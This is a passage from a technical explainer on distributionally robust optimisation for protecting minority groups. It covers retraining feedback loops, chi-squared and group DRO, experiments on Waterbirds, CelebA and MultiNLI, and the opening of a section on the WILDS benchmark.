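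The size of the set has to be based on knowledge of the likely change, such as differences between past years or between existing sites. Blanchet and colleagues write that the choice also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk and is "not purely a statistical problem". In the worked example, someone who expects the group's share to double can set the chi-squared radius to 0.125. This raises the worst case to 0.954, which covers the loss of 0.95. At that radius the adversary gives the fifth example about 40% of the weight, whether it represents a growing group or is mislabelled.

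## Unlabelled minority users in a system retrained on its own users

A deployed model can change the population it serves. For example, speech recognisers make more errors on minority accents. If speakers who get poor transcriptions stop using the product, they supply less of the training data for its next version, which tends to serve the remaining speakers with those accents even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* and proposed DRO as a way to interrupt it. They assumed that the developer does not know which group any user belongs to or how many groups there are, since online services often lack demographic information.

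### How a group shrinks

Write $n_k^{(t)}$ for the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $L_k(\theta_t)$ for their expected loss under the current model. In the next round the number is

$$n_k^{(t+1)}=n_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(L_k(\theta_t)\big)+b_k.$$

Here $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and $b_k$ is a constant number of newcomers. The developer then trains the next model on the new population, in which group $k$ has share $\alpha_k=n_k/\sum_j n_j$.

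Groups of equal size with equal losses would stay equal if nothing disturbed them, but chance always makes one group slightly larger. The next model then fits that group slightly better, and more of its members stay. For $K$ equal groups with a common loss $L$ and a strongly convex loss function, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that equal shares are unstable if

$$S>\frac{K\,(1-\nu(L))}{-\nu'(L)}.$$

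$S$ measures how much the groups' losses change when their shares change. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of $GH^{-1}G^\top$, where row $k$ of $G$ is the gradient of group $k$'s expected loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The right-hand side is small when retention is high or falls steeply with loss.

In the paper's simplest example, one group's data all have the value $-1$ and the other's all have $+1$. The system uses one estimate for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared error. With equal shares, the estimate is 0 and both losses are 1. If retention is $e^{-L}$, then $S=4$ and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so equal shares are unstable. If the second group's share rises to 51%, the estimate moves to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to about 0.96 and raises the other's to 1.04. About 38% of the larger group then stay, compared with 35%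 of the smaller. While the imbalance is small, it grows by about 10% a round and so doubles in seven rounds. The estimate eventually approaches the larger group's value.

Absolute error is worse because the median minimises it, so any imbalance in group size moves the estimate all the way to the larger group. No retention function makes equal shares stable.

Data from a commercial music platform are consistent with such a loop. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, analysed about 410 million interactions and counted users as lost after 30 days without an interaction. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendations, since niche listeners may differ in other ways. New users can also strengthen the loop. *Recommender Systems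 as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a platform where newcomers are more likely to belong to groups that are already more common. In the simulation, a nearly even split of 1,000 users becomes lopsided.

Standard fairness rules do not necessarily keep minority users in the system. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) studies systems in which a growing group receives more favourable decisions and the other group less favourable ones. Once a group's share begins to fall in such a system, it keeps falling. Equalising approval rates or false positive rates can fail to stop this if users leave for another reason, such as low accuracy. Similarly, DRO can retain users only if the training loss reflects what makes them leave.

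### Protection without group labels

If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, no data point can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group as in the population, because the group's members supply a share $\alpha$ of the data. An adversary can therefore reweight the population's data to match the group's without giving any example a relative weight $w$ above $1/\alpha$.

Hashimoto and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$, without the factor of one half. For a group of at most half the population, $(w-1)^2$ never exceeds $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, so neither does its average. A chi-squared set with that radius contains the group's distribution, and the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the group's loss:

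$$L_k(\theta)\le\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)],\qquad r=\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2.$$

The developer needs only $\alpha_{\min}$, a lower limit on the size of the groups to protect. The bound then covers every group at least that large, including groups nobody has thought of. For a minority share of 20%, the radius is $(5-1)^2=16$, or 8 if the divergence is defined with a factor of one half.

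A radius of 16 is larger than necessary to protect a group that makes up 20% of the population. For a group with population share $\alpha$, the weights $w$ average 1 and never exceed $1/\alpha$, so $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]=\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1$ is at most $1/\alpha-1$, which is 4 when $\alpha=0.2$. A radius of 16 covers groups as small as one seventeenth of the population, about 6%, and protecting them lowers the model's performance somewhat elsewhere.

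The trained objective is the dual form,

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell(\theta,Z)-\eta,0)^2\big]}+\eta\Big\}.$$

This formula follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, like the simpler chi-squared formula, but uses the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold $\eta$ instead of their deviations from the mean. The constant is $C=\sqrt{1+r}$. Only examples with losses above $\eta$ count, in proportion to the square of the excess. The developer fixes $\eta$, minimises the average squared excess with ordinary gradient methods, and then searches for the best $\eta$.

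Hashimoto and colleagues give the constant as $C=\sqrt{2(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2+1}$, about 5.74 for a 20% share. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) give $\sqrt{1+(1/\alpha-1)^2}$, about 4.12, which is the correct value for a radius of 16. The larger constant corresponds to a radius of 32, so its bound is still valid but looser. Zhai, Dan and colleagues also show that the CVaR of the worst 20% of losses bounds the minority's loss more tightly than the chi-squared worst case does.

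Keeping the minority's loss low in each round can also keep its share above $\alpha_{\min}$. Suppose the minority makes up 30% of newcomers, $\alpha_{\min}$ is 20%, and no group retains more than 90% of its users. The theorem of Hashimoto and colleagues then requires at least 85% of minority users to stay, provided the total number of users is no higher than 90% retention could sustain. If users leave in proportion to the error rate, the minority's error rate must be at most 15%. Under the theorem, a developer can check the DRO bound instead of the minority's unknown loss, but Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify because it depends on the retention function and the arrival rates.

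### The simulation and the autocompletion study

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated classification task. Each of two groups began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate on their group. One linear classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best classifier for one group alone was right only half the time on the other. In most of the ten runs, ordinary logistic regression rapidly lost accuracy on the smaller group after about 300 rounds. DRO with $\alpha_{\min}=0.2$ kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the smaller group made up 1% of the data, DRO classified 75% of its examples correctly.

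The second test used a text autocompletion system and human ratings. The training data were 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted into African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) by estimated demographic group. Hashimoto and colleagues trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on mixtures with 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90% AAE tweets. They trained one model with each method on each mixture, for a total of ten models.

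Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, completed 1,000 tasks, 50 for each combination of system and dialect. In each task, a worker retyped ten AAE or ten SAE tweets on an on-screen keyboard with the system's suggestions, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues counted each worker who said yes as a user who stays. They interpolated the answers to cover every possible mixture of dialects and used them in the retention model to simulate later rounds.

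| | Ordinary training | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction, AAE | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Retention, AAE | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Satisfaction and retention for SAE fell slightly. The ratings are direct evidence that DRO can improve a system for people typing minority-dialect text. The evidence about the retraining loop is weaker, because no one left and no one retrained a model on those who stayed. The workers were also retyping other people's tweets, and Hashimoto and colleagues did not recruit them as speakers of either dialect.

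Under DRO, AAE satisfaction was higher than SAE satisfaction, which is unexpected from a method that only limits the worst loss. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss therefore did not match satisfaction exactly, though in this case the mismatch favoured the minority.

### Why reweighting can fail for classifiers

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018, first posted in 2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues objected that DRO with an f-divergence can produce the same classifier as ordinary training when success is measured by error rate.

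The 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. An adversary who may reweight individual examples moves weight from the correct ones to the errors. Because the divergence is convex, the cheapest way to do so is to give all the errors one common weight and all the correct examples another. The worst case then depends only on the radius and the overall error rate $p$, and it doesn't matter whose examples the model gets wrong. For a chi-squared set it is

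$$p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$$

until it reaches 1, where it stays. Hu and colleagues proved for f-divergences in general that the worst case rises with $p$ until that point. Any classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst case. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a simpler version for CVaR, where the worst case is $p/\alpha$ or 1, whichever is smaller.

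Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. Classifier F has the lower error rate on the minority, but classifier E makes fewer errors overall. The worst cases below are for a chi-squared radius of 4, the smallest guaranteed to cover any 20% group.

| | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | Worst case, reweighting individuals | Worst case, reweighting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
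| Classifier E | 5% | 25% | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| Classifier F | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

Classifier E looks better than classifier F when an adversary can reweight individuals, as it does under ordinary training, even though E's error rate on the minority is two and a half times F's. With a radius of 16, both classifiers have a worst-case error rate of 100%, so the criterion cannot distinguish them.

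In practice developers train with a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, because the 0-1 loss gives gradient methods no direction to follow. The first of Hu and colleagues' two results for this case assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a common type of substitute loss that includes the logistic and cross-entropy losses. Under these assumptions, DRO predicts the label that is more probable in the training distribution wherever the adversary puts weight, as ordinary training does. The proof is by contradiction. If the robust classifier chose the less probable label for some input, the adversary must have given that label extra weight. But the classifier's loss is higher on the more probable label, so the adversary could have raised the total loss by moving weight back to it, which means its weights were not the worst case.

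The second result applies to finite data and limited models with a single numerical output, including neural networks. Any point where DRO training can settle is also one where ordinary training with a steeper loss function, which penalises large errors more heavily, could settle. The resulting classifier may differ from the one the original loss would produce, but training with the steeper loss is still an attempt to minimise the error rate on the training distribution, and it is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, where training and evaluation typically use the same loss, Hu and colleagues accept that the steeper loss may provide real robustness.

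Their remedy is to make the adversary reweight whole groups. They assume that each example belongs to a latent category and that the only change is a sub-population shift between categories. Despite the name, the developer has to supply the categories, for example the strains of an illness or the times and places of data collection. For a chi-squared set and a moderate radius, the worst case becomes

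$$p+\sqrt r\,\sqrt{\sum_z \alpha_z(p_z-p)^2},$$

where $\alpha_z$ is the share of category $z$ and $p_z$ is its error rate. The second term penalises differences between categories, so errors within a group no longer count against a classifier that treats the groups equally. In the table, this criterion selects F.

Hu and colleagues used linear classifiers to compare ordinary training, DRO on individual examples and DRO on groups in twelve experiments. The groups were classes in eight experiments and subclasses in four. The researchers measured each classifier's error under the worst reweighting of the groups. DRO on individual examples did worse than ordinary training in nine experiments, better in two and equally well in one. DRO on groups did better than ordinary training in eleven, but its average error was higher in all but one of the twelve. On a dataset of adults' incomes, it reduced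 the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% and raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. DRO on groups had the advantage of training for the kind of shift that the test measured.

### Which claims the objection affects

The objection undermines the step from a valid upper bound on each group's loss to a fairer classifier, because minimising the bound with the 0-1 loss gives no reason to prefer F to E. The bound itself remains valid for every loss function, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out in their reply. The instability of ordinary training is also unaffected, because that result does not involve DRO.

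The guarantee over time becomes very weak for the same reason. In the example where the minority's error rate had to be at most 15%, a radius of 16 guarantees this only if the overall error rate is below about 0.14%. Simple arithmetic shows that an overall rate of 3% is enough, because a minority making up 20% of users cannot have an error rate more than five times the overall rate.

The estimation examples still hold because they use the same graded loss for training and evaluation. The classification simulation used a logistic loss and a linear model with limited weights. DRO and ordinary training can choose different classifiers in that setting, so the simulation does not contradict Hu and colleagues. It shows that the difference can help a minority, but the theory does not guarantee that it will. The autocompletion result is based on people's ratings, so it doesn't depend on the bound.

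Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when losses differ much more between groups than within them. Otherwise the adversary selects unlucky individuals from every group, and the "minority" that DRO protects may not be a real group. They therefore consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

Outliers are a further problem for DRO. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Chi-squared and CVaR DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed about 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, chosen for their high losses, both methods became stable and performed well. *DORO* builds this into training by ignoring a small fraction of the highest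 losses at each step. The developer has to choose that fraction, and too large a fraction may exclude the people DRO should protect.

Other researchers restrict the adversary without requiring full group labels. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) lets the adversary reweight inputs but not their labels. It can then target a type of input on which the model does badly on average, but not individuals whose outcomes were merely unlucky. The basic method assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in every group, though an extension allows for limited differences. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020), the weights are instead set by a second model, which has to predict from the features and label where errors are common. A simple linear model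 worked best as the adversary, because it could find regions of frequent error but not memorise isolated outliers. The method raised the worst group's score on all three datasets tested, but it still deteriorated when the labels were noisy.

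## Image and text classifiers that rely on misleading cues

Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier can do well on them by recognising the background and ignoring the bird. It then fails on the few waterbirds that stand on land. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that the cue matches the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans.

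A developer who knows the cue can group the training examples by label and cue, then use DRO to protect the groups in which the cue misleads. The adversary can reweight only whole groups, as Hu and colleagues recommended, so it cannot concentrate on isolated outliers.

### Group DRO and its training algorithm

The uncertainty set of group DRO contains every mixture of $m$ predefined groups. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ for the group's share of the mixture. The expected loss on the mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. Since the shares are non-negative and sum to 1, this is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. A mixture that consists only of the worst group reaches that value, so the objective simplifies to

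$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

With group losses of 0.2 and 1.0, for example, an even mixture has a loss of 0.6, and the worst mixture is the second group alone. The set of mixtures therefore includes a population of only the rarest group. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished classifier receives only the image or text.

An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked out the worst group at each step. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found it unstable in some settings and replaced it with one that shifts weight between groups gradually. It starts with equal weights $q_g$ and repeats two updates. The first raises the weights of groups with high losses and rescales them to sum to 1:

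$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\,e^{\eta_q L_{h}(\theta)}}.$$

The second is an ordinary gradient step on the model, with each group's gradient multiplied by its new weight:

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. The first update is an exponentiated gradient step, because $L_g$ is the rate at which the mixture's loss rises with $q_g$.

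Suppose the two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 start with equal weights and $\eta_q=0.5$. The first weight becomes $0.5\times e^{0.1}\approx0.553$ and the second $0.5\times e^{0.5}\approx0.824$. Dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives about 0.40 and 0.60, so the second group now counts about one and a half times as much as the first in the model's update. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach about 88% after five updates. In practice, its loss falls as the model is trained more heavily on it, so its weight grows more slowly.

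Computing every group's full loss at every step would be slow, so the published algorithm draws a group at random, draws an example from it, and uses that example's loss to update the group's weight and the model. Implementations do the same with small batches. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. For convex losses, the gap between the averaged solution's worst-group loss and the lowest possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

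### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets that have since become standard. In each dataset, a group is a combination of a label and a cue.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds a land background. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

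In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and 1,387 show blond men, according to *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026). A classifier that labels every man as not blond misclassifies less than 1% of the training images by doing so.

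Each example in the MultiNLI dataset is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a cue for that label. Dividing the examples by label and by whether they contain a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

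### Why regularisation matters

Group DRO on its own often made little difference. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained text model, on MultiNLI. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO. Group DRO worked only after the researchers limited how closely the model could fit the training data, by stopping training early or strongly penalising large parameters.

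| Dataset and setting | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
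| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings its loss close to zero in every group. The adversary can still move weight between groups, but the worst-case loss stays close to zero and the gradients that the weights multiply are tiny. Such a model is nearly optimal for both ordinary training and group DRO. It may still use gender as a shortcut and have memorised the 1,387 blond men as exceptions, which does not help it classify blond men outside the training set.

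Regularisation prevents the model from memorising the exceptions, so lowering one group's training loss raises another's. Ordinary training leaves the small groups with the higher loss. After a single pass through CelebA, it classified 14.2% of the worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO reached 85.1%. Because the models had not memorised their examples, their training accuracy carried over to new images much better. Regularisation therefore lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 41.1% to 25.0% on CelebA and from 60.0% to 6.7% on Waterbirds.

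Waterbirds is a partial exception to this account. Under standard settings, both methods classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst test group and ordinary training reached 60.0%. This is plausibly because many models fit the 4,795 training images perfectly, and the group weights influence which of them training reaches before the losses vanish. Regularisation still raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by another nine points.

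The form of regularisation also matters. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties gave similar or worse results, and only early stopping helped.

### Group size and fixed weights

Even a regularised model generalises less well from a small group than from a large one. With group DRO and a strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 for the largest. Equal training losses therefore produce unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in each group:

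$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \max_g\Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

The constant $C$ has to be tuned. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term added to each group's loss is about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two totals are equal only when the training loss on the smaller group is about 0.23 lower. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. In ordinary training, the same term would add a constant to the average loss and have no effect on the model.

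A developer who knows the groups could also use fixed weights, for example by sampling every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned fixed weighting, ordinary training and group DRO over the same range of penalties and stopping times.

| Worst-group accuracy after tuning | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
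| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone achieved more than four-fifths of group DRO's improvement, so knowing the groups and balancing them matters more there than the worst-case objective. On MultiNLI, equal sampling overemphasised the rare group and did worse than ordinary training, whereas group DRO gained 11 points. Group DRO weights groups by how hard they are to fit, which group size predicts poorly.

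In theory, the right fixed weights can match group DRO if the losses are convex, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. If the losses are non-convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

### Reducing the need for group labels

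Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and tuning it requires labels for the validation set, the held-back data on which developers compare settings. On CelebA that means labelling more than 180,000 images. Group DRO can still help when the labels are inexact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. To choose the labels, someone still has to suspect the right cue or one close to it.

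One way to save labels is to predict them. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, trained a classifier to recognise the cue from a small labelled sample and used its probabilities as partial group memberships. If the classifier gives a waterbird photograph a 70% probability of a water background, the photograph counts 0.7 towards the waterbirds on water and 0.3 towards the waterbirds on land. With $p_{ig}$ for the membership of example $i$ in group $g$, the group's loss becomes

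$$L_g(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell(\theta,z_i)}{\sum_i p_{ig}}.$$

On CelebA, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 labelled images, while group DRO reached 88.7% with 182,637. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the result is evidence that the method matches group DRO with far fewer labels, but not that it is more accurate. Keeping the probabilities did help, since worst-group accuracy was only 87.5% when Ghosal and Li rounded each prediction to a single group and ran ordinary group DRO on the same 988 labels. A version that took its groups from a zero-shot classifier, without any group-labelled examples, reached 88.8%.

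Other methods infer the groups from a first model's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly in the ordinary way, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that gives them extra weight. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) includes a calculation of why these mistakes help identify the minority groups, where the cue disagrees with the label. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in 95% of the data and the first model follows the cue 98% of the time. The model then makes mistakes on $0.05\times0.98=4.9\%$ of the data by following a wrong cue and on $0.95\times0.02=1.9\%$ by departing from a correct one. The minority groups make up 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes. The calculation assumes that the first model relies almost entirely on the cue and that the labels are correct, since mislabelled examples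 would also be among the mistakes.

Ghosal and Li compared several methods by the labels they use. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), in the table below, predicts group labels from a small labelled set and the unlabelled training data, then applies group DRO. CVaR DRO reweights individual examples instead of groups.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
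| Ordinary training | None | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | Validation set | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SSA | Validation set | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Probabilistic groups | 5% of validation set | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Probabilistic groups | Validation set | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Every method in this table that clearly improves on ordinary training uses some group labels, even if only to choose its settings. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 76.0% when only 5% of the validation set had group labels.

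### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues questioned whether the whole network needs robust training. They trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds and tested it on the usual images, then on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on the grey background. For a network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both grey-background results are close to the 95.5% achieved by a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight in the final decision.

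The remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer, using logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Refitting takes minutes. In the *SAGE* (2026) comparison, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, against 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. The Waterbirds result is partly due to better data, because DFR works best with held-out examples, usually from the validation set, and the Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

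DFR can work only if the information it needs reaches the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this information could be lost when the cue was much simpler than the real feature and agreed with the label in every training example. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes lose key attributes before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

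Group labels can be useful even after training. Some classifiers return a set of possible labels, with a score threshold chosen so that the set contains the correct one 90% of the time. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports a Waterbirds test in which an ordinary model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Across the paper's experiments, the worst group's rate differed by up to 36 percentage points between training methods when all groups shared a threshold. With a separate threshold for each group, the differences were at most 2.4 points, and ordinary models did about as well as robust ones. The drawback is that some sets contain both "waterbird" and "landbird", which makes them correct but uninformative. Robust training still tended to make the worst group's sets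 smaller.

### Changes within a group

Group DRO allows for changes in the proportions of the groups but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. A few dozen or even a thousand examples may not represent a minority group well enough for this assumption to hold. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested the assumption by changing only the smallest group. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, but all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% on this version.

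Their alternative lets the adversary not only reweight the groups but also move each example a limited distance, as in a Wasserstein set, without changing its label. Distance is measured in the features that enter the network's last layer, where small changes are more likely to be meaningful than small changes to pixels. The limit is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so examples in small groups may move further. Each training step first shifts an example's features in the direction that raises its loss, then uses the higher loss to update the group's weight and the model.

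| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO | With movement inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, glasses only in the test set | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, ducks and similar birds in training, seabirds in the test set | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Coloured digits, rotated by 90° in the test set | 65.9% | 71.8% |

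The changes to Waterbirds and the digits also applied only to the smallest group. The larger set does not reduce performance on the original data and improves it in every altered test, but does not solve the problem. On CelebA, the new method still loses 18 points when the glasses appear. DFR scored 50.3% there, worse than group DRO.

Label errors also affect the Waterbirds rows, because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones, so the correction removed more than a third of the apparent errors in the worst group. Differences of one or two points between methods on the original dataset are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

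### When the minority has only a few examples

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) examined a harder situation, typical of medicine, in which data are scarce and the cue is almost always right. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, including 8 training and 2 validation images from each minority group. They first trained a network normally, then applied each correction method to it using correct group labels.

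Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy in eight of nine tests, but the gains varied widely. On synthetic images of bright and dark squares, accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3%. On CelebA's blond-hair task, with two minority groups, it rose only from 38.2% to 39.4%, which means two more correct classifications among the 165 photographs of blond men in the test set. DFR lowered it to 35.8%. The CelebA network had already fitted all its training images, so both methods began with losses close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO achieves little under that condition. The test therefore shows how hard it is to repair a trained network using its own training data. It is weaker evidence about group DRO used from the start of training, which is the usual practice.

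Choosing settings was also unreliable. Accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model can look perfect by luck. In a test on smiling faces, worst-group accuracy after group DRO was 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with inaccurate ones, which makes sense only if chance played a large part in the selection. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem in the original experiments by balancing the backgrounds within each class in the Waterbirds validation set, and they warned that tuning would be noisier with a skewed validation set.

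Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically with spectral relevance analysis, which clusters images by which parts of them influenced the network's decision. It worked on the squares, but on the blond-hair task it tended to group the portraits by background colour instead of gender and produced no usable labels. On the smiling faces, where the cue was the opacity of a watermark, it assigned 30 images to one of the minority groups, and only 20% of those assignments were correct.

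The most consistent method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. It edits images until the network's answer changes, has a teacher model judge whether the correct answer has changed too, and adds the images whose correct answer is unchanged to the training data. It had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine tests. But the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was trained on balanced data, so the method used information that group DRO lacked. In effect, it replaces group labels with expert judgements on thousands of edited images.

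## Tests on shifts found in practice, including hospital records

Researchers built Waterbirds around a known misleading cue and gave group DRO the groups that this cue defines. Deployed models are also exposed to shifts that nobody designed, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a lender starts serving another region, and the developer may not know which differences matter. Tests on such shifts have been much less favourable to DRO, which has often done no better than ordinary training.

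### The WILDS benchmark

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled the ten datasets in *WILDS* with help from specialists in the relevant fields. Every example belongs to a domain, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue slide or the camera that took a wildlife photograph. In five of the datasets, the test domains are absent from the training data. For instance, Camelyon17 tests a tumour classifier on slides from a new hospital, and iWildCam tests an animal classifier on photographs from new cameras. In CivilComments, which concerns toxic online comments, the groups depend on the demographics that a comment mentions. Every group appears in training and only the proportions change. A model's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The other four datasets combine new domains with changed proportions.

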